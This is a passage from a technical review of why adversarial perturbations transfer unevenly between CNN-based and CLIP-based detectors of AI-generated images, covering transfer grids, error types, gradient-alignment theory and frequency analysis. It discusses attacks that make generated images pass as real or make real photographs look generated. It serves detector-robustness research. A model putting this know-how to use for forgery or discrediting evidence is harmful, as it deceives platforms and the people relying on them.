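| Corvi and UnivFD | 20.5 / 4.5% | 6.9 / 56.7% | 16.7 / 28.1% |
| Corvi and DRCT-CLIP | 25.2 / 6.0% | 4.1 / 58.4% | 47.1 / 33.0% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt and UnivFD | 19.9 / 23.5% | −2.8 / 52.2% | 15.9 / 24.7% |
| DRCT-ConvNeXt and DRCT-CLIP | 33.6 / 74.9% | 0.7 / 92.0% | 45.3 / 78.8% |

The Synthbuster results follow the same pattern as Eddoubi and colleagues' grid at 16/255. The pattern on Chameleon is completely different: CLIP-based perturbations seriously degrade both CNN-based detectors, while CNN-based perturbations barely affect the CLIP-based ones. Without Chameleon, the averages for both Corvi pairs would show stronger transfer from CNN to CLIP than from CLIP to CNN.

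Low clean performance can't fully explain why the CNN-based detectors are more vulnerable to transferred attacks on Chameleon. Their clean AUROCs are 63.0 and 69.6, but DRCT-CLIP's is only 70.7, and CNN-based perturbations lower it by no more than 4.1%. Random corruption is not a good explanation either, since the CLIP-based attacks leave the CNN-based detectors with AUROCs between 5.6 and 33.3, far below chance.

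Only the DRCT-ConvNeXt pairs are asymmetric in the same direction throughout. In both pairs and all three collections, perturbations made against the CLIP-based detector affect DRCT-ConvNeXt more than perturbations made against DRCT-ConvNeXt affect the CLIP-based detector. Eddoubi and colleagues found the same direction at every budget, but this is less independent confirmation than it seems, because both teams used published DRCT weights and may have measured the same trained network. Of these two studies, only the one by Eddoubi and colleagues shows the other clear asymmetry, between the ResNets and RINE, because Mavali and colleagues did not test RINE.

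### Missed fakes and false alarms

AUROC combines two kinds of error that matter to different people. A *fake-to-real* error lets a generated image pass as a photograph, which is what a forger wants. A *real-to-fake* error flags a real photograph as generated, which could help someone discredit inconvenient evidence.

De Rosa and colleagues measured the two types of error separately, using PGD attacks at strengths from 1 to 64. Attacks from CLIP-based surrogates on CNN-based targets succeeded mainly in getting generated images classified as real. CLIP-based targets were more vulnerable to having real images classified as generated, but only at strengths where image distortion is no longer negligible.

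Each doubling of a perturbation's 2-norm lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by about 6 decibels. The ratio is roughly 30 decibels at strength 16, so an attack that keeps using its budget in the same way would reach about 24 at strength 32 and about 18 at strength 64, where the noise is heavy and visible. Someone could still use such an image to trigger a false alarm, but a human moderator would probably notice something wrong with it.

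This makes transfer from CLIP to CNN more worrying for a platform that mainly wants to catch generated images. De Rosa and colleagues similarly conclude that CLIP-based detectors are more robust to fake-to-real attacks, which they consider probably more relevant in practice. However, this finding is about the type of error and does not show that one direction produces more total errors at every strength.

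### Could the measures explain part of the disagreement?

In De Rosa and colleagues' experiments, attacks crafted on CLIP-based detectors cause CNN-based detectors to classify generated images as real. In Eddoubi and colleagues' experiments, such attacks barely reduce the AUROC of the CNN-based detectors Wang and Corvi. Differences in training and images could explain the discrepancy, but so could the choice of measure. An attack that moves all scores in the same direction can flip many classifications while barely changing the AUROC.

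Let $s_g$ and $s_r$ be the detector's raw scores for a random generated and a random real image, before the final step that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. That step preserves their order, so AUROC is the same either way. Suppose a perturbation lowers the score of every generated image by $a$ and that of every real image by $b$. The new AUROC is

$$P(s_g-a > s_r-b) = P(s_g-s_r > a-b).$$

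AUROC depends only on the difference $a-b$, so it does not change if $a$ and $b$ are equal, however large the shift. Errors at a fixed threshold depend on $a$ and $b$ separately.

Take four real images with raw scores of −4, −3, −2 and −1 and four generated ones with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The threshold is 0, so the detector labels all eight correctly and its AUROC is 1. Now consider two attacks:

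- An attack that works as intended lowers the generated images by 5 and raises the real ones by 5. The generated images end up between −4 and −1 and the real ones between 1 and 4. All eight labels are wrong and AUROC is 0.
- An attack that pushes both classes equally towards "real" lowers all eight scores by 5. The generated images again end up between −4 and −1, but the real ones are now between −9 and −6. The detector misses every generated image, so the flip rate is 50%. AUROC is still 1.

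A common shift towards "real" can flip at most 50% of the images in a balanced test set, because it never makes a real image look generated. De Rosa and colleagues' ceiling of 46% at strength 8 is compatible with such a shift, but a flip rate close to their ceiling of 64% at strength 16 would also require some real images to be classified as generated.

CLIP-based perturbations may therefore push the scores of real and generated images in the same direction on some CNN-based targets, for instance because any change to fine detail hides the generator's traces. De Rosa and colleagues would then record many missed fakes where Eddoubi and colleagues record almost no loss of AUROC. This is a hypothesis, because neither paper reports how the scores of the two classes move for these pairs. Missed fakes alone cannot confirm it, since they also occur when only the scores of generated images move.

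There is some evidence of common shifts, though with the roles of the families reversed. Mavali and colleagues also tested images shrunk to 75% of their size and compressed as JPEGs. Without an attack, DRCT-CLIP's AUROC on these images was 73.2 and its accuracy was 63.8%. Perturbations from Corvi barely changed its AUROC, which was 71.7, but lowered its accuracy to 50.6%. A detector that still ranks images this well but labels only half of a balanced set correctly must be giving nearly every image the same label. The published averages don't show which label, so this could be a shift towards "generated".

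A shift towards "generated" does appear in the same team's test of HIVE, a commercial detector, on Chameleon images. They attacked HIVE with perturbations computed jointly on their four detectors and used HIVE's suggested threshold of 0.9. When they doubled the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255, HIVE caught 82.0% of generated images, up from 72.0%, even though the attack is meant to push those images towards "real". It correctly labelled only 69.4% of real images, down from 82.0%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 77.0 to 75.7%, because the two effects nearly cancelled.

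The choice of measure can change which direction looks stronger. For Corvi and UnivFD, transfer looks stronger from CLIP to CNN by averaged AUROC (25.9% against 15.2%), but stronger from CNN to CLIP by accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Corvi's perturbations lower UnivFD's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while UnivFD's perturbations lower Corvi's by 12.5. For Corvi and DRCT-CLIP, the two directions are nearly equal by AUROC, but Corvi's perturbations lower DRCT-CLIP's accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 13.8 points in the other direction. For both pairs that include DRCT-ConvNeXt, transfer is stronger from CLIP to CNN by either measure.

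Perturbations made against DRCT-CLIP reduce DRCT-ConvNeXt's AUROC to 16.4, but its accuracy is still 44.5%. An AUROC this low means that the detector usually ranks real and generated images in the wrong order. If its threshold lay between the two classes, accuracy would be lower, which suggests that most images, real and generated, fall on the same side of the threshold.

A common shift cannot explain why Eddoubi and colleagues disagree with Mavali and colleagues, because both use relative AUROC drops. The difference in image collections is a more promising explanation, since the pattern Eddoubi and colleagues found appears on Synthbuster but not on Chameleon. Reporting missed fakes and false alarms separately for every cell of a transfer grid would show how much the choice of measure contributes to the other disagreements.

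### Attacks on generated images alone

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test for one type of error in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. They attacked only generated images and measured *recall*, the share of these images that the target detector still labels as generated at a threshold of 0.5. Low recall means the attack succeeded.

Their four detectors include one CNN-based and two CLIP-based designs:

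- GramNet is a ResNet-18 that analyses texture statistics.
- RINE is the frozen-CLIP detector from the earlier studies, here in a version trained on Latent Diffusion images.
- D³ compares CLIP features of an image with those of a copy whose patches are shuffled. It is unrelated to the D³ dataset, from which Eddoubi and colleagues took their test images.
- SPAI is a vision transformer that analyses the image's frequency spectrum. It does not use CLIP, so it belongs to neither family.

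The team ran three attacks. MIG and MuMoDIG compute a new perturbation for each image, limited to 16/255 in the ∞-norm. Tricker is a neural network that the attacker trains once against a surrogate. It can then rewrite any image in a single pass. Its changes have no fixed limit, but its training penalises differences from the original.

Tricker produced the largest asymmetry. With RINE as the surrogate, GramNet's recall fell from 93.5% to 6.2%, but with GramNet as the surrogate, RINE's recall barely changed, going from 96.0% to 96.4%. In both cases, the images came from generators that Tricker had not been trained on.

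The team also gives figures for all pairs after doubling the width and height of the attacked images. Enlargement alone lowers average recall by less than one percentage point, so these figures are a reasonable guide to the effect of the attacks. The table shows recall for five pairs. "None" is the target's recall on enlarged images without an attack.

| Surrogate and target | None | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
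|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE to GramNet | 93.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GramNet to RINE | 94.0% | 92.7% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| D³ to GramNet | 93.3% | 61.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| GramNet to D³ | 85.3% | 84.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| D³ to RINE | 94.0% | 25.7% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| RINE to D³ | 85.3% | 58.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| SPAI to GramNet | 93.3% | 97.9% | 11.4% | 93.9% |
| GramNet to SPAI | 85.2% | 94.1% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
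| RINE to SPAI | 85.2% | 86.8% | 64.7% | 59.3% |
| SPAI to RINE | 94.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 81.7% |

Under every attack, adversarial examples transfer more strongly from CLIP to CNN than from CNN to CLIP in both cross-family pairs (RINE with GramNet and D³ with GramNet). This agrees with De Rosa and colleagues' finding that CNN-based targets are more vulnerable to fake-to-real errors. However, both pairs use the same CNN, and GramNet is unusual. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowers its recall from 93.5% to 0.5% even without an attack, so some of its losses may come from a general sensitivity to altered pixels.

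However, GramNet does not fail under every change. Blurring raises its recall to 98.7%, and it still catches 97.9% of generated images after Tricker attacks from SPAI and enlargement. Its collapse under attacks from RINE therefore depends on the surrogate and can't be explained by random damage. The experiment doesn't show how a more robust CNN such as Corvi would have performed.

Asymmetry also occurs between D³ and RINE, two detectors built on the same CLIP encoder. Before the images were enlarged, Tricker attacks between them left recall at 16.76% in one direction and 47.81% in the other. Awad and colleagues don't say which figure belongs to which direction, but the 16.76% is almost certainly for attacks from D³ on RINE, because these are clearly stronger on the enlarged images. The asymmetry depends on the attack as well as on the two detectors, since MIG and MuMoDIG work very well in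 both directions and slightly better from RINE to D³.

The contrast is even sharper for SPAI and GramNet. MIG perturbations computed on SPAI reduce GramNet's recall to 11.4%, but MuMoDIG perturbations leave it at 93.9%, even though MuMoDIG is a refinement of MIG and both attacks had the same budget. Testing with a single attack is evidently not enough to show that one detector is a good surrogate for another.

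Transfer also depends on which generator made the images. Awad and colleagues used BigGAN, two versions of Stable Diffusion, the vector-quantised diffusion model VQDM and the autoregressive model VAR. When Tricker was trained and tested on images from the same generator and the surrogate was also the target, recall averaged 0.7%. But when Tricker networks were trained against D³ on images from the other four generators, recall on BigGAN images was still 42.6%. Attacks transferred well between generators in most other combinations, and training on VQDM images worked best on average.

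The effectiveness of MIG, which needs no training images, also depends on the generator. With full access to GramNet, MIG reduced recall on VAR images only to 17.6%, compared with an average of 1.6% across all detectors and generators. In Mavali and colleagues' results, changing the image collection reverses which direction of transfer is stronger for Corvi. Whether changing the generator can do the same is unclear, because the published figures for detector pairs are averages over generators.

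Results conflict on how vulnerable RINE is to CNN-based perturbations. Those from Eddoubi and colleagues' ResNets reduce its AUROC by more than a third, whereas in Awad and colleagues' experiment, GramNet's perturbations leave its recall at 79% or higher after enlargement. GramNet, which was trained on images from the face generator StyleGAN, may be a poor surrogate. Another possible explanation is that CNN-based perturbations mainly make real photographs look generated to RINE, as De Rosa and colleagues found for CLIP-based targets at high strengths. RINE's AUROC would then fall while its recall on generated images stayed high. Awad and colleagues could not have detected this because they attacked no real images.

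## Why do perturbations cross between the families so poorly, and why unevenly?

A perturbation fools a second detector if it pushes the image in a direction that detector is also sensitive to. Transfer depends on how closely the two detectors' sensitive directions align and on how strongly the second detector responds. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula that separates these two influences. Later work on perturbation frequencies suggests why CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors are sensitive to different directions, but nobody has yet shown that frequency is the cause.

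### Gradient size and gradient alignment

Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the original image $x$, and $g$ the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. For a small perturbation $\hat\delta$, the target's loss changes roughly linearly:

$$\ell(x+\hat\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \hat\delta^{\top} g .$$

The attacker doesn't know $g$ and so maximises $\hat\delta^{\top}\hat g$ instead. If the budget limits the 2-norm to $\epsilon$, the best choice is a step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, $\hat\delta = \epsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. Substituting this into the first formula gives the effect on the target:

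$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top} g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In a white-box attack the gradients coincide, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Demontis and colleagues use a loss equal to the target's raw score, with its sign set by the true label, so the formula also gives the change in the score. Cross-entropy leads to the same perturbation because, with only two classes, its gradient differs from that loss's gradient only in length.

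The formula does not depend on the length of the surrogate's gradient, and the cosine is the same whichever detector is the surrogate. To first order, then, asymmetric transfer under the 2-norm must come from differences in the targets' gradient norms relative to their *margins*, where a target's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold.

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, both classify an image correctly with a margin of 2. A's gradient norm is 10, B's is 40, the cosine between the gradients is 0.1, and the perturbation budget is $\epsilon = 1$.

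- A perturbation computed on A changes B's score by 1 × 40 × 0.1 = 4. This exceeds the margin, so B's label flips.
- A perturbation computed on B changes A's score by 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1. A's label stays correct.

White-box attacks would fool both detectors easily, with score changes of 10 and 40.

The gradient norm is hard to interpret without the margin. If B's margin were 8, each perturbation would move the other detector's score halfway to the threshold, and the asymmetry would disappear. Multiplying all of a detector's raw scores by four also multiplies its gradients and margins by four, so its labels stay the same. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across types of model. In their experiment on handwritten digits, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

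In De Rosa and colleagues' tests, PGD with full access fooled every detector on every image. Under the formula, this suggests that $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ was larger than the margin. When a perturbation of the same size fails to transfer, the likely reason is a small cosine.

A small cosine can still be useful to an attacker. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026. The invented detectors' cosine of 0.1 is almost 40 times larger. Although their gradients are nearly perpendicular, a perturbation from one affects the other far more than random noise of the same length would.

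Demontis and colleagues tested their account on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines and malicious Android apps from harmless ones. They trained surrogates and targets on separate data and found that attacks transferred significantly better between models with better-aligned gradients. Their models were small, though, ranging from linear classifiers to networks with two hidden layers. De Rosa and colleagues report no gradient angles for their detectors, so a small cosine between the two families' gradients is only inferred from the transfer results.

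### Alignment under the ∞-norm

The symmetry of the cosine holds for the 2-norm, which De Rosa and colleagues used for PGD. The other large grids come from attacks under the ∞-norm, where the first-order perturbation is $\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(\hat g)$. As a fraction of the white-box effect, its effect on the target is

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i |g_i|} .$$

This fraction can change when the detectors swap roles. Suppose an image has only three colour values, and the loss gradient is (3, −1, −1) for A and (1, 1, 1) for B. An attack on B raises all three values, which changes A's loss by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 per unit of budget. An attack on A raises the first value and lowers the other two, which changes B's loss by 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and makes B more confident in the correct label. The cosine between the gradients is 0.17 whichever detector is attacked. So the asymmetries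 that Eddoubi and colleagues measured could come from unequal alignment as well as from differences in sensitivity.

If differences in sensitivity are the main cause of the unevenness, transfer should be stronger towards the more sensitive detector in each pair, giving a consistent ranking. The clear asymmetries in that grid fit such a ranking, with DRCT-ConvNeXt the most vulnerable, followed by RINE and then by Wang and Corvi. But the ranking can change with the images, because gradients and margins both depend on them. This may be why Mavali and colleagues found that some of the asymmetries involving Corvi reversed between image collections.

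### What the approximation leaves out

The formula assumes that the target's score changes linearly along the whole perturbation, but the loss surface is curved, possibly more so for transformers. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) measures gradient variation in three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It reports 0.345 for the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 0.268 and 0.247 for the CNNs DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18. If CLIP-based detectors behave similarly, the gradient at the original image predicts changes in their scores less accurately than it does for CNN-based detectors.

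The formula also describes a single step, whereas PGD's later steps can fit the perturbation to irregularities that exist only in the surrogate's loss. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters by comparing seven attack methods on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. Perturbations computed on the CNN Inception-v3 succeeded against ViT-B/16 at rates from 20.4 to 56.7%, depending on the method.

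All seven methods were tested on the same two classifiers, so the classifiers' gradients at the original images were also the same. The cosine between those gradients therefore can't explain why one method succeeded almost three times as often as another. The most successful method looks for a broad region where the surrogate's loss stays high, because a narrow peak in one model's loss is less likely to exist in another's.

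This gives the surrogate a larger role than the first-order formula does. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised models, which have smoother loss functions, make better surrogates for attacks on test images. They are also harder targets than weakly regularised models of the same type, because their gradients are smaller. A smooth detector could therefore produce perturbations that transfer well while resisting those made on other detectors. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that training surrogates on adversarial examples improves transfer between CNNs and transformers in both directions.

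### The frequencies of the noise

To learn why the two families' gradients might point in different directions, De Rosa and colleagues examined the perturbations using the Fourier transform, which splits them into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across many pixels, and high frequencies to changes between neighbouring pixels. For each detector and attack, the team measured the energy at every frequency in 1,000 perturbations of real images and 1,000 of generated ones, then averaged the results.

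Perturbations against CNN-based detectors have strong components at medium to high frequencies, spread about equally in all directions. Those against CLIP-based detectors have most of their energy at medium to low frequencies, and their spectra form a cross along the horizontal and vertical axes.

The cross comes from CLIP's patches, which are 14 or 16 pixels wide in these detectors. CLIP applies the same linear map to every patch, so the gradient within each patch is a mixture of the same fixed patterns. The proportions of that mixture can change abruptly at patch borders, creating horizontal and vertical edges. Horizontal edges spread energy along the vertical frequency axis, and vertical edges spread it along the horizontal one.

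In the simplest case, the perturbation is constant within each patch of width $w$ and varies randomly from patch to patch. Its energy at horizontal frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, is then proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi w f)}{\sin(\pi f)}\right)^{2},$$

which is zero at $1/w$, $2/w$ and so on. For patches 16 pixels wide, the zeros are at 0.0625, 0.125 and further multiples. Real perturbations also vary within patches, but De Rosa and colleagues found regular zeros of this kind along both axes of the CLIP-based spectra. The patches are therefore a convincing explanation for the cross.

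The link between these spectra and weak transfer is looser. Let $P_A(f)$ be the share of A's gradient energy at frequency $f$, and $P_B(f)$ the share of B's. The inner product of two images can be computed from their Fourier transforms, which gives an upper limit for the cosine:

$$|\cos\theta| \le \sum_f \sqrt{P_A(f)\,P_B(f)} .$$

If the gradients had no frequencies in common, their cosine would be zero and nothing would transfer to first order. But even a small overlap allows a fairly large cosine. Suppose A has 90% of its energy in a high band and 10% in a low band, while B has the reverse. The cosine can then be as high as $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$. Even with a 99-to-1 split, it can reach about 0.2, twice the cosine at which A's perturbation fooled B in the example above.

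Overlap doesn't guarantee transfer either, because waves of the same frequency can be out of step and cancel in the inner product. So the spectra are good evidence that the two families are sensitive to different changes, but the difference in frequency may explain only part of the weak transfer. De Rosa and colleagues show the spectra as images but don't give the share of energy in each band, so the limit for their detectors is unknown.

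Results for one of their CNN-based detectors, a standard ResNet-50, suggest that frequency plays a role. Its early downsampling removes much of the fine detail, while the other three CNNs keep the full resolution. Perturbations against the standard ResNet-50 have more of their energy at low frequencies than those against the other three. Perturbations transfer very well among those three but poorly from them to the standard ResNet-50. In this case, transfer therefore follows the frequency of the perturbations more closely than the family of the detector.

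By the same logic, CLIP-based perturbations should work better on a standard ResNet-50 than on a full-resolution one, but they hardly do in Eddoubi and colleagues' grid. At 16/255, they lower AUROC by an average of 4.5% for Wang, which has the standard design, and 4.1% for the full-resolution Corvi. Both drops are too small to distinguish from the effects of noise, so they are weak evidence against the idea.

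De Rosa and colleagues suggest that the spectra also help to explain the different types of error, but don't explain how. Perhaps the arms of the cross extend into the higher frequencies that CNN-based detectors use, where CLIP-based noise could hide a generator's faint traces and make a generated image pass as real. Making a photograph look generated would be harder, because the noise would have to imitate those traces. In the other direction, a CNN-based perturbation may need to be very strong to put enough energy into the lower frequencies that affect CLIP.

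### The low-pass test and the complementarity conjecture

A perturbation's spectrum shows which frequencies can change a detector's score most easily, but the detector may rely on other frequencies to classify unaltered images. To test this, De Rosa and colleagues used a low-pass filter to remove all frequencies above a chosen bandwidth $B$, then measured two detectors' accuracy and AUROC on the filtered images. The detectors were a full-resolution ResNet-50 and a fine-tuned CLIP model, both with the same strong augmentation.

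The CLIP-based detector reached its best performance at $B = 0.2$. The CNN-based detector needed $B = 0.3$ to reach a similar level, so it relies heavily on the band between 0.2 and 0.3. In cycles per pixel, the usual unit, a wave with a frequency of 0.2 repeats every five pixels. The "low" frequencies that are enough for the CLIP-based detector can therefore include fairly fine texture as well as the shapes of objects.

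The team sees this as support for a *complementarity conjecture*: the two families reach the right answer from different evidence, with CNNs relying more on fine detail and CLIP on coarser structure. The same group had raised the idea earlier in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*. One of that paper's arguments is based on passing images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs them. This mainly alters high frequencies, and it misleads CNN-based detectors but hardly affects CLIP-based ones.

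Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, swapped frequencies between images. They reconstructed real photographs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, much as DRCT does for training, which gave them near-identical copies with traces of the generator. They then combined the low frequencies of each photograph with the high frequencies of its copy, and vice versa. Their detectors used frozen features from either MetaCLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type model, or DINOv3, which was trained on images without captions. One version of the DINOv3 detector also had a small fine-tuned component.

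The scores of all these detectors followed the low frequencies. When the team replaced only the 0 to 0.05 frequency band of a copy with that of the real photograph, the label changed from generated to real. This is causal evidence because the rest of the image stayed the same.

Some of the insensitivity to high frequencies may come from image preparation. The photographs were 512 pixels wide, and the detectors take images resized to 224 pixels. If the hybrids were also resized, they lost most of their content above 0.22 cycles per pixel before they reached the encoder. The scores stop changing at a cut-off of about 0.25, close to that limit. Resizing can't explain the effect of the lowest frequencies, which survive it. The experiment included no CNN-based forensic detector, so it tests only the CLIP half of the conjecture.

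Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, also conclude that CLIP-based and forensic detectors fail in different ways and provide complementary evidence. They compared the scores of CLIP-based detectors with descriptions of photographic qualities. Images that scored higher for "generated" tended to look cleaner, more carefully composed and more polished, while lower-scoring images tended to show the messier conditions typical of real photographs. These associations varied strongly with the training data, so CLIP-based detectors may not all rely on the same kind of trace.

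This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cozzolino and colleagues' argument that what an image depicts plays only a marginal role. A polished look also involves contrast, noise and smoothness, which can differ between two images of the same scene. Willi and colleagues' results are correlations, so they can't show whether changing those qualities would change a detector's decision.

CLIP does respond to fine detail, though. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that adds high-frequency changes to an image and measures how much the image's features from a frozen CLIP model change. The method relies on these features changing more for real images than for generated ones, so it could not work if CLIP ignored high frequencies.

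A detector's access to fine detail may also depend on which of CLIP's layers it uses. In Eddoubi and colleagues' grid, perturbations from Wang and Corvi reduce AUROC four to five times as much for RINE, which uses every block, as for UnivFD, which uses only the final features. Willi and colleagues cite several studies in which intermediate layers carry more low-level traces, which could explain why RINE is more vulnerable to CNN-based noise. RINE's larger trained network on top of the encoder is another possible reason.

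### What would test the cause

The noise spectra measure sensitivity, and the low-pass test shows which frequencies two detectors depend on for unaltered images. Neither experiment changes the frequencies and then measures transfer. The two families differ in their patches, pre-training and architecture as well as in the frequencies they respond to, and any of these differences could cause the poor alignment.

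De Rosa and colleagues' other attacks offer a rough test of whether frequency is the main barrier. The diverse-input attack and the attack that optimises over compressed and resized copies both put more of their energy at low frequencies than PGD does. If frequency were the main barrier, they should transfer noticeably better than PGD from CNN-based surrogates to CLIP-based targets. The diverse-input attack does transfer better overall, but the team describes the differences between the attacks' grids as minor. The shift in frequency may have been too small to matter, and the attacks differ from PGD in other ways.

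A cleaner experiment would run PGD on a CNN-based surrogate, remove all of the perturbation's frequencies above 0.2 after every step and scale the result to the usual 2-norm. If mismatched frequencies cause the weak transfer, these perturbations should fool CLIP-based targets far more often than unfiltered perturbations do. If transfer stayed weak, the two families would have to rely on different features within the same frequencies. A control perturbation with the same energy at every frequency but random phases would show how much of the effect came from simply degrading the image.

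Another option is to change the detectors. In *Frequency Bias Matters*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested four kinds of CNN on faces with the high frequencies removed. Accuracy fell on images from the generator used in training, but ResNet-18 and Xception became much better at detecting images from another generator and images altered by compression, noise or a one-step adversarial attack. The high frequencies had evidently made these two networks less reliable outside their training conditions.

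To apply this design to transfer, researchers would train CNN-based and CLIP-based detectors on the same images, once with all frequencies and once with only the low ones. If frequency is the main barrier, perturbations should pass much more easily between the two low-frequency detectors. If transfer remained weak, architecture or pre-training would be the more likely cause. Filtering might also make the CNN less sensitive overall, so researchers should divide each transferred effect by the white-box effect on the same target.

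### Comparison with ordinary image classification

In recent experiments on classifiers that recognise objects, perturbations usually transfer better from transformers to CNNs than the other way round. The table gives the share of perturbed images that fooled the target. Zhang and colleagues' figures are ranges over seven attack methods with a budget of 16/255. The other two rows come from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared attacks that train a network to produce the perturbations, such as CDA and BIA, with a budget of 10/255.

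| Source | CNN to transformer | Transformer to CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16: 20.4 to 56.7% | ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3: 66.6 to 84.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-101 to ViT-B/16: 19.6 to 55.1% | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-101: 75.6 to 88.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, CDA | ResNet-152 to Swin-B: 11.8% | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50: 74.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, BIA | ResNet-152 to Swin-B: 22.2% | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50: 21.8% |

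In Zhang and colleagues' results, even the least successful attack crafted on the transformer succeeds more often than the most successful attack transferred to it. Under the first-order account, this may be because ViT-B/16 is less sensitive relative to its margins than the CNNs are. The advantage depends on the attack, however, since BIA (last row) does equally badly in both directions.

Other studies disagree about how much the difference between families limits transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025), perturbations computed on a transformer fooled CNNs 83.8% of the time and other transformers 84.7% of the time. The gap is wider in *TESSER* (2025), at 74.4% for CNNs and 86.9% for transformers, although that attack controls the frequencies of its perturbations to improve transfer. The survey *In Transformer We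 Trust?* (2026) describes transfer between CNNs and transformers as difficult in both directions.

There is good reason not to expect the same pattern from forensic detectors. When both kinds of object classifier have to recognise a dog, much of the evidence is in its shape and texture, so a perturbation that damages this evidence is likely to harm any model. A generated image, however, can contain several separate traces, each of which may be enough to identify it as generated, so two detectors can both be right while using different traces. Liu and colleagues similarly caution that findings about frequency in natural-image classification don't apply directly to generated images.

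The success rates also measure different things. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, and mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a successful attack. A detector has only two labels, so a perturbation must move the score across one boundary. This difference alone could make transfer look easier in object classification. In the forensic results, neither direction of transfer is consistently stronger. In Eddoubi and colleagues' grid, transfer between the families is about equally strong both ways when averaged over pairs.

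Still, a comparison with object classifiers weakens the case that frequency alone explains the weak transfer. De Rosa and colleagues point out that earlier studies of object classifiers found the same cross-shaped noise in attacks on transformers and a similar divide between low and high frequencies. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, perturbations made on transformers fool CNN classifiers most of the time. Perturbations can evidently transfer well despite a difference in frequency when both models depend on the same image features. The weak transfer between forensic detectors may therefore be due more to the variety of traces available to them than to frequency.

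## How much depends on training and design details rather than on the family?

Perturbations pass almost perfectly between some CNN-based detectors and hardly at all between others, so the family alone can't decide whether an attack transfers. The best way to find out what else matters is to compare detectors that differ in only one respect. De Rosa and colleagues trained all eight of their detectors on the same images, which gives them four such pairs:

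- a standard ResNet-50 and one without early downsampling;
- two full-resolution ResNet-50s, one with light and one with heavy augmentation;
- a full-resolution ResNet-50 and a full-resolution ConvNeXt, both with heavy augmentation;
- two fine-tuned CLIP models, one with light and one with heavy augmentation.

Most other evidence comes from comparing published designs that differ in several ways at once, so it can rule out explanations but rarely confirm one.

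### Early downsampling

De Rosa and colleagues conclude that a CNN's backbone affects transfer less than details such as downsampling in the first layer. In their tests, transfer stayed high when a ConvNeXt replaced a full-resolution ResNet, but a single downsampling step in the target made it low.

In the grids from Eddoubi and colleagues, Corvi's perturbations succeed almost completely against Wang, lowering its AUROC to 0.01 at both 8/255 and 16/255. They should have failed, because the two detectors differ in the same step. This pair is a less clean comparison because Corvi's training also uses stronger augmentation, but a second difference between the detectors would normally weaken transfer, so it doesn't explain this result.

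Attack strength is unlikely to explain the conflict. Mavali and colleagues measured an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels for PGD at 8/255. De Rosa and colleagues used two attack strengths, with lower bounds of 36 and 30 decibels on either side of that value, and found only minor differences between the grids at those strengths.

The choice of measure can explain only part of the difference in results. When its AUROC is near 0, a detector mislabels about half or more of a balanced test set at any threshold. The flip rate for Corvi's attack on Wang could therefore be as low as 50%, which is a smaller figure than the 99% drop in AUROC but still not weak transfer.

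The norm could matter too. Under the ∞-norm, PGD uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, which changes the gradient's mix of frequencies. If the gradient's values behave like correlated Gaussian noise, their signs keep $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of their energy in the original mix and spread the rest more widely. Part of a high-frequency perturbation from Corvi would then fall at the lower frequencies that survive Wang's downsampling. However, De Rosa and colleagues' diverse-input attack is a variant of the sign method, and its grid looked much like the one for PGD, so the norm is probably not the whole explanation.

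The remaining possible explanation is the training images. De Rosa and colleagues used latent-diffusion images, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues retrained Wang and Corvi on D³, where the generated images are compressed to match the photographs. Compression may have erased so much fine detail that Corvi learned to rely on coarser traces that Wang can also detect. This is a guess, and De Rosa and colleagues also compressed images at random during training, so the datasets may differ less than they seem. Retraining their standard and full-resolution ResNet-50s on D³ and repeating the attack would test this.

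### One-way transfer among CNNs

The table shows the relative AUROC drops between the four CNN-based detectors in Eddoubi and colleagues' grid at 16/255, including the patch-based Ca24.

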